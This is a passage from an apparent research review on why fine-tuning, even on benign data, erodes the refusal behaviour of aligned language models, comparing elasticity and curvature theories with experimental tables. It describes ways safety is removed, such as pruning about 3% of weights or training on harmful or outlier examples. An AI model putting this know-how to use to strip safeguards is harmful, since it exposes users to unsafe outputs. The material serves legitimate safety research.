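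To test this, the group trained models on four sets of refusals, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. Among models with the same current safety score, those trained on more uniform refusals lost safety faster, even when the new data were ordinary Alpaca examples. The fixed sentences are also short, so models trained on them saw fewer tokens of alignment data, and elasticity could explain part of the difference.

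Bach and colleagues tested whether training on benign data makes aligned models revert toward their pretrained state. They trained two aligned models on 3,000 Dolly examples, then measured the KL divergence between each resulting model and its pretrained and aligned versions.

| Model and examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mid-sized gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
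| Qwen-2.5-7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mid-sized gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The examples that damaged safety most also left the models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But in every case Llama stayed far closer to its aligned version than to its pretrained one. People wrote the Dolly answers, so those answers may simply resemble pretraining text more than an aligned model's usual answers do. If so, any learning from them would look like reversion.

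Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients of individual examples with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients pointed somewhat more in that direction, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no relationship in the middle layers. They call this support preliminary, which seems right.

### Curvature

#### The Fisher matrix

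The theory of Springer and colleagues starts from the weights instead of the data. Changing a model's weights by a given distance can alter its predictions a lot or hardly at all, depending on the direction. The Fisher information matrix, F, records this sensitivity. To build it for safety, one takes answers to safety-related requests, computes how each answer's log-probability responds to every weight, and averages the products of those responses. For a small change in the weights, Δθ, the damage is

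safety loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

where safety loss means the KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the safety requests. This has the same form as the sharp-minimum formula behind the nine pairs. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a move of 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second.

Springer and colleagues argue that benign training damages refusal because training follows a curved path. If only a few directions are sensitive, training along a straight line in a random direction should do little harm. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction has, on average, a share d/n of its squared length inside any given d dimensions. For a model with 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that share is about one part in eight million.

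#### Three conditions and a fourth power

They prove their main result for models that meet three conditions:

1. **Safety is concentrated.** A small number of directions are highly sensitive, and the rest hardly matter.
2. **The new task starts out harmless.** Its initial gradient, g, points almost entirely away from the sensitive directions.
3. **The path bends toward them.** The new task's loss surface is curved in such a way that the gradient turns toward the sensitive directions as training proceeds. A number γ (gamma) gives the strength of the turn, weighted by sensitivity.

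The path after a short time t is approximately

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t·g + ½t²·Hg

where H holds the second derivatives of the new task's loss. The term −t·g is the straight-line part of the path, and under the second condition it contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The term with t² is the bend. A car that sets off parallel to a wall with its wheels slightly turned approaches the wall in the same way, slowly at first and then faster.

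The weighted drift into the sensitive directions is therefore at least about ½γt². Safety loss goes with the square of the drift, so

safety loss ≥ about ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the time multiplies the bound by 16. With γ = 0.2, it rises from 0.005 at t = 1 to 0.08 at t = 2.

Some new tasks overlap with safety from the start, as training on harmful answers surely does. For these tasks, the drift grows in proportion to t and the loss grows as t², so doubling the training time quadruples the loss. They cause damage sooner than tasks whose loss grows as t⁴, because t² is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

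#### What the fourth-power law leaves open

The published proof doesn't quite establish the law, because its lower bound isn't secure for small t. The formula for safety loss is an approximation whose error can grow as t³. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1, they are 0.001 and 0.0001), so the error could be larger than the t⁴ effect in the early period that the law describes. The bend also has to outgrow the small initial overlap that the second condition allows. A more careful proof might repair this, since the damage can't be negative, which limits the error.

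The mathematics also describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Developers mostly use optimizers such as AdamW, which change the weights along a different path.

Springer and colleagues conclude that the loss of alignment is inevitable, but only for models and tasks that meet all three conditions. They didn't measure the third condition, which is the crucial one, because calculating the bend for a model with billions of weights takes too much computing power.

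The theorem applies to any skill, including general capabilities. If a model's arithmetic depends on a few sensitive directions and training on the new task bends toward them, arithmetic should also decay as t⁴. The theory predicts that safety decays faster only if safety has sharper curvature or a stronger bend than other skills. Ung and colleagues found sharper minima for two of their three safety tasks, which is some evidence of this, but Springer and colleagues didn't compare safety with other skills.

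#### The experiments

Their experiments test the first condition and a consequence of the theory. To test the first condition, they computed a compressed Fisher matrix for each block of weights, using 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, and found that a few directions had most of the sensitivity. This is partly a result of the method, because a matrix made from 100 gradients can have at most 100 directions with any sensitivity, and these matrices had 4,096 dimensions. The steep drop among the largest values is more informative, but without the same calculation for arithmetic or knowledge, we can't tell whether safety is unusual.

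Next they fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an "overlap score", which puts the change in weights into the formula for safety loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. These are some of the average ratings:

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
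| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. The main exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected for risk, which did a lot of damage without a clearly higher overlap. Qwen's result on GSM8K also fits the theory poorly. Training on these arithmetic problems made Qwen nearly as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, although the paper reports much lower overlap for benign datasets as a group.

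With LoRA, the overlap score showed no clear relationship with harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so a Fisher matrix from before training no longer describes the model well. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen the bend, which the score doesn't capture. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory still has little support for LoRA, which many developers use. Two of the Llama LoRA runs also ended a hundredth of a point below the original harmfulness rating, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is slightly too strong.

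None of these experiments tests the exponent, which would require measuring safety at many points early in a run. The group rated models only before and after training, and they did not test any capability. The fourth-power law seems to have no published critique yet.

### Safety basins and sparse safety weights

Two earlier findings, both from 2024, often appear as evidence that safety is fragile. They support this less directly than they seem to.

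In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of four aligned models, including Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in random directions. They scaled each shift to the size of the weights in each layer and tested the resulting models on 80 AdvBench requests. Small shifts didn't affect safety, but beyond a certain distance it collapsed abruptly. They named the safe region around the original weights the "safety basin". *AsFT* (2025) formally defines it as the set of bounded random changes that keep the attack success rate under a chosen threshold.

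Capabilities, by contrast, were best at the original weights and declined gradually as the random changes got larger. Under small changes, then, capabilities start to fall while safety holds, which is the opposite of what we would expect if safety were simply more fragile. Once the changes are large enough, safety falls much more steeply than capabilities.

The d/n calculation shows why the effects of random pushes are a poor predictor of the effects of fine-tuning. A random push has almost no component in any small set of sensitive directions, so it can be long and still harmless. Fine-tuning can move the weights along those directions and do damage over a much shorter distance. Peng and colleagues found that training on harmful examples moved models out of the basin.

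They also measured the basin with a score called VISAGE, which averages the remaining safety margin over random changes to the weights. The four original models had nearly the same attack success rates on the full AdvBench (0.2% to 2.5%) but different VISAGE scores. A model can therefore be much closer to the edge of the basin than its refusal rate suggests. When Bach and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on random examples from Dolly, a benign dataset, its VISAGE score fell by more than a quarter, from 78.5 to 57.0, while its attack success rate rose by only about 11 points.

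Peng and colleagues found wider basins in larger models when they changed the weights at random. Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost safety faster at first when trained on unsafe answers. Both can be true because the two groups changed the models in different ways, but neither result alone shows whether larger models hold up better under benign fine-tuning.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that safety depends on. For each weight in two Llama 2 chat models, one of their methods estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero:

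importance = |weight × gradient of the loss|

They calculated this once for refusals of harmful requests and once for ordinary instructions, then set to zero weights that ranked high only for refusals. Removing about 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six tests of general ability stayed mostly intact. A similar method, which removes directions in each weight matrix rather than individual weights, needed to remove only about 2.5% of the directions.

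This is strong evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability, but weaker evidence that refusal is unusually fragile, because Wei and colleagues searched for weights whose removal would hurt refusal and leave general ability intact. A search for weights that matter for arithmetic but not for refusal might find an equally small set. The small number of safety weights also doesn't imply that refusal decays quickly. If fine-tuning changed weights at random, only about 3% of its changes would land on the safety weights.

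Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the safety weights during fine-tuning, but this protected the models only against small modifications. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. If so, a model can stop refusing even though the weights behind its refusals haven't changed. That is a problem for any theory that fine-tuning erases safety by overwriting a small, fixed part of the model.

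### Steep then flat, or flat then steep

Under the elasticity theory, safety behavior should decay quickly at first and then slowly, because the pull toward pretrained behavior should weaken as the model approaches it. This prediction is based on the spring analogy and the rebound experiments, since the theorem covers only the initial rate. Under the curvature theory, safety behavior should change little at first and then decay at an increasing rate, at least when the new task doesn't initially overlap with safety.

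The exponents depend on which measure researchers plot. In the curvature theory, the safety loss grows as the square of the drift, but the share of refusals lost is roughly proportional to the drift as long as that share is small. The fourth-power law for the loss therefore becomes a second-power law for refusals.

| Theory | Early shape | Safety loss when training time doubles | Lost refusals when training time doubles |
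|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | steep | about 2 times | about 2 times |
| Curvature, with overlap from the start | steady | 4 times | about 2 times |
| Curvature, without overlap | flat, then steep | 16 times | about 4 times |

For curvature, these multiples assume that the loss stays close to its lower bound.

#### How a smooth change can look sudden

A sudden drop in refusals doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Suppose that a model either refuses or complies, and take the log-odds of refusing, which is the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying. If further training lowers the log-odds at a constant rate, the refusal rate changes like this:

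| Log-odds of refusing | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50.0% | 11.9% | 1.8% |

Every step in the table is equally large in log-odds. The refusal rate falls by 10 points in the first step, 38 in each of the next two and 10 in the last. The formula of Huang and colleagues contains the same effect, because it multiplies every change by

(probability of a safe answer) × (probability of an unsafe answer)

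This product is 0.25 when safe and unsafe answers are equally likely and about 0.02 when the model gives safe answers 98% of the time. This is the same ceiling effect that hides small losses of safety on AdvBench.

The way researchers generate answers can make the drop even sharper. If the model always picks its most probable token, it refuses a given request every time until complying becomes more likely, and after that it always complies. When many test requests have similar margins between refusing and complying, the model switches on all of them at nearly the same point. Peng and colleagues generated answers this way, so the steep walls of the safety basin may be partly due to their test method.

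The six-step harmful run of Qi, Panda and colleagues has a hint of an S-shape, but it looks simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a successful attack rose by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two, so safety declined fairly steadily for four steps and then more slowly, with no sign of acceleration. The curvature theory would predict roughly this pattern for new data that overlap with safety from the start, but so would many simpler accounts.

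#### Benign runs

Benign data provide a better test, but the evidence is mixed. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety fell steeply early in training on SQL queries and chat summaries, which looks like elasticity. But elasticity predicts that the fall will slow when the model gets close to its pretrained behavior, and in these runs the attack success rate leveled off far below the base model's. The first-tokens theory explains this plateau better.

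In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' long run on Qwen3-8B, safety held and then collapsed, which resembles what the curvature theory predicts. However, the weights' drift along the danger direction had slowed by the time safety collapsed, while the theory needs drift that speeds up. This doesn't refute the theory, because the danger direction isn't the same as the sensitive directions of a Fisher matrix. But a threshold in the test or an edge of the safety basin would explain the pattern without any acceleration.

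Measuring log-odds would make the theories easier to tell apart. After every gradient step, researchers could record the log-odds that the model begins its answer to each harmful request with a refusal, and the log-odds that it picks the correct option on multiple-choice questions. They wouldn't need to generate or judge any answers. Elasticity predicts that the log-odds of refusing will move first and fastest, and that the gap between the two measures will widen with the amount of pretraining data. Curvature without initial overlap predicts that the log-odds of refusing will fall about four times as far in twice the time.

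## Training choices that widen or close the gap

In the curvature theory, the damage to a skill depends on how far the weights move and in which direction. Developers influence both when they choose the settings, data and training method. Some of these choices protect refusal and capabilities about equally, while others protect one much more than the other.

People who publish fine-tuned models make all of these choices at once, with mixed results. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares public fine-tunes of Llama and Qwen models with the originals. General capability fell by an average of 9.5 points in the Llama models and 9.2 in the Qwen models, which the paper ranks as the largest loss overall, ahead of safety. We need experiments that change one choice at a time to find out which ones matter.

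### Learning rate, batch size and number of steps

The learning rate scales every gradient step, and the batch size determines how many steps one pass over a dataset takes. For 14,400 examples, one pass takes 900 steps with batches of 16 and about 56 with batches of 256.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor training settings, rather than an inherent tradeoff, cause much of the reported safety loss. They trained three aligned models on Dolly with ordinary settings and with the best settings they could find. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to AdvBench and to WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. It also shows their scores on harmless requests and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

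| Model and settings | AdvBench, harmful | WildJailbreak, harmful | Harmless requests | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ordinary | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% | 32.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ordinary | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% | 42.6% |
| Phi-3 3B, ordinary | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9% | 37.3% |
| Phi-3 3B, tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6% | 40.6% |

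Better settings improved both safety and factual accuracy in all three models. Only the score on harmless requests fell, by 5 to 9 points, perhaps because the tuned models kept more of their general tendency to refuse. The comparison leaves out the original models' scores, so we can't tell whether the settings protected safety more than accuracy.

Training settings clearly explain a large part of the loss on AdvBench, but the tuned Qwen and Phi models still answered 13% and 18% of its requests. These results are evidence against treating the size of the loss in any one experiment as a fixed property of the model. They are consistent with Springer and colleagues' claim that some loss is inevitable under certain conditions, because their theory also predicts less damage from less training.

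Gentler training settings also protect capabilities. In Joshi and colleagues' tool-use runs, a lower learning rate with smaller batches cut the drop in IFEval score from 33 points to 3. Kim and colleagues instead recommend larger batches, which mean fewer steps at the same learning rate. Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate as well, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives 0.0063 for the run that lost 33 points and 0.0051 for the run that lost 3. These totals are similar, so the size of each step probably mattered more than the total amount of training.

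Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of an aligned model. At one noise level, its safety had disappeared while its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test, was still falling slowly. Large random changes therefore damage safety more than capability, as Peng and colleagues also found. Fine-tuning, however, doesn't change the weights at random.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, possibly because little safety was left to lose. Harmfulness also peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20, so smaller batches weren't always worse.

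The effect of longer training is less consistent. Fraser and colleagues cite one study that found slightly less harm after five passes over the data than after one, and another that found harm generally increased. The learning rate may explain some of this. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the attack success rate stayed high throughout training with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but fell from 15.6% to 8.6% with a lower one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety usually worsened in the first one or two passes and then improved, but they don't know why. By contrast, *GR-SAP* (2026) reports that harmfulness kept rising as four models trained on arithmetic and competition mathematics.

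Longer training can also close the gap without preserving safety. In Guo and colleagues' long run on Llama, refusal had little further to fall, so the decline in knowledge caught up with the decline in refusal.

### What the new data contain

The type of training data can change which skill declines more. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, instruction data weakened refusal more than news articles did, but news articles lowered the science score more.

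Training a model on instructions with helpful answers probably makes it more likely to answer requests helpfully in general, including harmful ones, because harmful requests have the same form as ordinary instructions. News articles contain no requests, so training on them can interfere with the model's knowledge without teaching it to comply.

The results in *HyperSafe* (2026) fit this explanation. LoRA training raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, with the largest increases on instruction-following and commonsense data. But Alssum and colleagues found far more damage from arithmetic than from sentiment labels, so the form of the data isn't the whole explanation.

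Safety loss also varies with the instruction dataset. Kim and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.0% on AdvBench after training on 15,000 examples from Orca, compared with 16.0% for Dolly and 18.5% for Alpaca. Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on a closely related dataset and found almost no loss of safety on AdvBench but a large loss on harder requests, so Kim and colleagues' conclusion that Orca introduced no safety risk is too strong.

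#### Similarity to the original safety data

Most developers don't release their safety data, so it is hard to test how those data affect later losses. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) instead built their own aligned models by training the base versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,774 safety examples.

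For each new task, they selected the safety examples most similar to the task data, the least similar ones, or a random set. They measured similarity by the cosine between a model's hidden states at the last token of each example. Then they fine-tuned the aligned models on the new task. These are the results for the 7B model after training on Alpaca:

| Safety data | Harmful answers | Safe responses lost | MT-Bench, out of 10 | MT-Bench loss |
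|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,774 examples | 3.3% → 32.3% | 30% | 6.68 → 5.96 | 11% |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0% → 44.7% | 41% | 7.01 → 6.89 | 2% |
| 5,000 random | 6.7% → 41.3% | 37% | 7.28 → 6.04 | 17% |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7% → 39.7% | 35% | 7.11 → 6.78 | 5% |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7% → 48.3% | 34% | 6.98 → 6.14 | 12% |
| 1,000 random | 21.7% → 56.3% | 44% | 7.03 → 6.31 | 10% |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3% → 45.3% | 31% | 6.93 → 5.99 | 14% |

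In all seven rows, the model lost a larger share of its safe responses than of its MT-Bench score. The MT-Bench losses look slightly smaller than they are because the scale starts at 1 rather than 0. The starting scores for the similarity-selected sets are averages over models built for four different tasks.

Across both model sizes and two benign tasks, Alpaca and chat summaries, the least similar safety data always gave the safest final model. Harmfulness averaged about 6 points lower than with the most similar data. However, random data did worse than the most similar data in three of eight comparisons, so the pattern isn't perfectly regular.

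The 10.3-point difference that Hsiung and colleagues emphasize comes from the 13B model trained on chat summaries. But models given the most similar data were already 6.3 points more harmful on average before that training, so similarity may account for only about 4 points of additional safety loss.

Similarity also made little difference to how fast safety decayed when the group trained the 7B models on explicitly harmful answers. Harmfulness rose from about 22% to 70–73% in five steps, whichever set of 1,000 safety examples the model had learned from.

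Hsiung and colleagues suggest that new data similar to the safety data activate the same internal features, so the new gradients change the weights that encode safety. In contrast, Kim and colleagues found that, of the three datasets they compared, the one most similar to a public safety dataset did the least damage. But its similarity score was only 0.013, and they doubt that similarity can explain the result. Kim and colleagues also varied the new data, whereas Hsiung and colleagues varied the safety data.

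However, training on Alpaca lowered the harmfulness of a 7B model from 63.3% to 55.3% when the model's earlier training had included no safety examples. Alpaca may therefore move models toward its own moderate level of compliance, rather than simply erase earlier safety training.

### Imitation, preference optimization and reinforcement learning

Instruction fine-tuning can push a model to imitate answers it would almost never write, whereas reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives. DPO also usually learns from prepared answers, but it penalizes large changes to the model. In CapTrack, it did far less damage than instruction fine-tuning.

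#### How far each method moves the model

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, express the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning through two versions of KL divergence:

imitation minimizes Σ target(y) × log [target(y) / model(y)]

reinforcement learning minimizes Σ model(y) × log [model(y) / target(y)]

Here y is a possible answer, and "target" is the ideal distribution of answers for the new task. Imitation gives most weight to answers that are likely under the target, so the model has to spread its probability to cover them. Reinforcement learning gives most weight to answers the model already produces.

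In a simulation with a single-peaked model, imitation caused slightly less forgetting than reinforcement learning. With two peaks, one for old behavior and one for new, reinforcement learning moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact. The two-peak version is probably more realistic, because real language models have many kinds of behavior. But reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far away.

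The group then trained aligned models on instruction-following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle. The "drop" is the average loss, in points, on tasks the model didn't train on:

| Model and new task | Imitation: gain | Imitation: drop | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
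| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the average drop. That average combines capability tests with two safety tests, so it can't show which skill benefited more, and gains on some tests could offset losses on others.

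In two smaller models, imitation moved predictions 12 to 32 times as far as reinforcement learning did, as measured by KL divergence. However, this distance had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, so it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

The penalty that keeps reinforcement learning close to the original model mostly didn't explain the advantage either, because removing it usually made little difference. Fresh answers mattered more, since imitation caused little or no forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of every pass. Answers generated only once, by the original model, weren't enough to achieve this, although they preserved most of the safety in Fraser and colleagues' control run.

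#### Safety after each method

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, tested safety separately. They compared Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and before and after imitation of worked solutions. These are the results for the aligned models on 1,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers | Safe responses lost |
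|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% → 17.1% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% → 15.7% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation, OpenThinker | 9.9% → 27.5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | imitation, s1.1 | 9.9% → 50.3% | 45% |

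Cho and colleagues report that reasoning accuracy held steady or rose modestly after reinforcement learning. They also conclude that safety didn't decline, since the average rate of harmful answers across all their models fell by 3.2 points. But that average includes a base model that gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests before training, and its improvement offset small safety losses in the aligned models. The 32B model's rate of harmful answers rose by 5.8 points, nearly four standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, although its results on four smaller tests barely changed.

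Imitation still did much more damage. But the comparison isn't controlled, because other groups had trained the imitation models on different data, which included long written reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that models trained on such reasoning more often produced reasoning that justified giving harmful answers, and that this tendency rose with their attack success rate. Models trained without written reasoning didn't show the same relationship. Some of the damage that Cho and colleagues measured may therefore come from the reasoning data rather than from imitation.

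Reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model more capable than imitation does. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* also compared the two methods on the same questions. Imitation scored higher on reasoning, including 95.1% against about 86% on MATH500, and neither method was consistently better on general skills.

Cho and colleagues offer a theory of why reinforcement learning should preserve safety. Let p(r) be the original probability of a way of answering, r, and let g(r) be its chance of earning a reward. The ideal trained model has

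new probability of r ∝ p(r) × exp(g(r) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for drift. If success and safety are statistically independent, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged.

The proof's main weakness is that it treats each request separately. Training on arithmetic doesn't reward answering harmful requests, so the ideal model would respond to them exactly as before. Real models forget because all requests share the same weights, which the theory leaves out.

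Its worst-case bound is also loose. With the small values of β in these experiments, the ideal model would give nearly all its probability to correct answers. If the original model was right 80% of the time, the bound would still allow safety to change by 50 points.

#### Preference training and the original alignment

*Objective Matters* (2026) compared several training objectives on matched data and found consistent tradeoffs between safety and capability. This is better evidence that the objective matters than a comparison between unrelated public models, though the paper doesn't establish why the objective has this effect.

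Using DPO for the original safety training gave no lasting protection in a test by Guo and colleagues. They aligned a Llama 3.1 model with DPO until its attack success rate was zero, then trained it to imitate Alpaca answers. The rate rose to 67.0% after 100 examples and 67.9% after 5,000. Evidently, the fast early loss can also occur in models that didn't learn refusal by imitation.

The benefit of training a model on its own answers also applies to safety training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tested safety training on answers the model generates as it trains. This method preserved knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following at least as well as imitation methods did, within the margin of error. In one case, using imitation to train a 20-billion-parameter model against jailbreaks left it with single-digit accuracy on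 all three tests, while the new method preserved much more of its accuracy.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA limits how much training can change the weights, so one might expect it to slow the loss of both safety and general capabilities. Kim and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat fit this expectation. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 3.7% and raised the TruthfulQA score from 32.6% to 42.8%, but it lowered the score on harmless requests from 80.5% to 73.3%.

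A training choice can reduce both safety loss and knowledge loss and still widen the gap between them. In Guo and colleagues' longer runs, Llama and Qwen both lost less safety and less knowledge with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Llama's gap widened because its knowledge loss shrank much more than its safety loss, while Qwen's gap almost closed. Other settings also differed, so LoRA may not be the only cause.

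*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. Models trained with LoRA forgot the least in 9 of 12 settings, but they forgot the most in one Qwen setting with an unusually high learning rate.

Other safety results range from improvement to substantial loss:

- *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that benign LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a 3-billion-weight Llama model from 82% to 95%.
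- Asif and Amiri found substantial safety losses after LoRA training on GSM8K, though smaller ones than after training on harmful data.
- *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) found a larger safety loss with LoRA than with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose settings and checkpoints by accuracy on the new task, as developers usually would. Training Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic raised its accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, while harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. Training it on science reasoning raised accuracy from 48.1% to 74.1%, and harmful answers fell to 3.6%. Some smaller models did worse. For example, harmful answers from Llama-3.2-1B rose from 9.4% to 17.1% after training on yes-or-no questions. The study used only LoRA, so it can't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. It also measured only the newly trained skill, so older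 capabilities may have declined.

### Model size

Larger models lost more safety and capability in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. With the full safety dataset, training on Alpaca reduced the 13B model's safe responses by 32% and its MT-Bench score by 16%, compared with 30% and 11% for the 7B model. The difference in safety was much larger after training on chat summaries, which reduced safe responses by 49% for the 13B model and 27% for the 7B model.

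Vishnubhotla and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, was the only one whose average harmfulness increased by the end of training, while both 8B models finished close to where they started. CapTrack found no clear relationship between size and refusal loss, and Cho and colleagues saw only a slight difference between 7B and 32B models under reinforcement learning. Despite its size, the 32B model trained on s1.1 data lost 45% of its safe responses.

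Evidence on capabilities conflicts too, partly because Luo and colleagues used test accuracy and Bethune and colleagues used pretraining loss. Differences in learning rate can also confound comparisons between model sizes. Chen, Razin and colleagues, for example, used a rate 20 times as high for their 1B and 1.5B models as for their 7B and 8B models, and such choices are common.

### The theory of safety–capability tradeoffs

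*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two ways to preserve safety during further training: mixing in safety data and keeping the weights close to those of the aligned model.

#### Mixing in safety data

Developers often can't get the original safety data, so they use a substitute. They then minimize

loss on the new task + λ × loss on the substitute safety data

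where a larger λ gives safety more weight. The theory limits how far the result can fall short of ideal safety. That limit shrinks as λ grows and as the substitute becomes more similar to the original safety data.

The limit on lost performance in the new task is

λ × Σ (share of request x in the safety data) × KL(safety answer to x ‖ task answer to x)

The sum covers only requests that appear in both datasets, so if the datasets share no requests, mixing them need not reduce performance on the new task. If they share requests but give different answers, the model can't match both.

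This resembles the conflict between instruction data and refusal, but real datasets rarely contain the same requests. In practice, a model trained to answer one request may also answer a different, harmful one. The formula leaves out this generalization.

#### Staying near the aligned model

If training can move the weights by at most ε, the additional safety loss is at most

L × ε

where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change near the aligned model. The same argument works for any older skill, with its own value of L. A tighter limit on movement therefore reduces the maximum loss of safety and of capability in the same proportion. The ratio between those maximums depends on the landscape around the aligned model, which connects this result to the curvature theory.

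The paper's matching result for the new task needs a correction. It gives a minimum improvement of ‖g‖² / (2L′), where g is the gradient of the new-task loss and L′ is an upper bound on that loss's curvature. This minimum doesn't depend on ε, so it implies an improvement even when the weights can't move. The minimum is correct only if ε is at least ‖g‖ / L′. For a smaller ε, the guaranteed improvement is ε‖g‖ − L′ε² / 2.

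#### Can the losses be separated?

The theorems give upper limits on the losses, so they don't prove that a tradeoff is unavoidable. For ordinary fine-tuning with no safety data, λ is zero and the limit on the safety loss becomes infinite, so it doesn't help a developer estimate that loss.

In the experiments with Llama 2 7B, Chen, Shen and colleagues measured "safety" as the loss on Orca, a general instruction dataset, so these experiments don't test refusal either. They found that substitute data worked better when the answers came from a similar model, and that code conflicted with Orca less than Alpaca did. These results support the theory as an account of competing datasets but are only indirect evidence about refusal.

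Direct tests suggest that developers can prevent much of the safety loss while keeping the new skill. When Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples equal to 3% of the chat-summary data, the 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 2.7%, while its summary score stayed at about 51%. With Alpaca, the same method reduced harmful answers from 32.3% to 21.7% and lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.96 to 5.66. *GR-SAP* found that mixing in 10% safety data prevented much of the safety loss with little loss of accuracy on the new task. *HyperSafe* used a separate safety method after training, which brought the rate of harmful answers below 1% and kept accuracy within one point of the fine-tuned model's.

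*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues that further training shifts safety behavior to less influential parts of the model without erasing it. That would explain why developers can restore safety without retraining the new skill from scratch.

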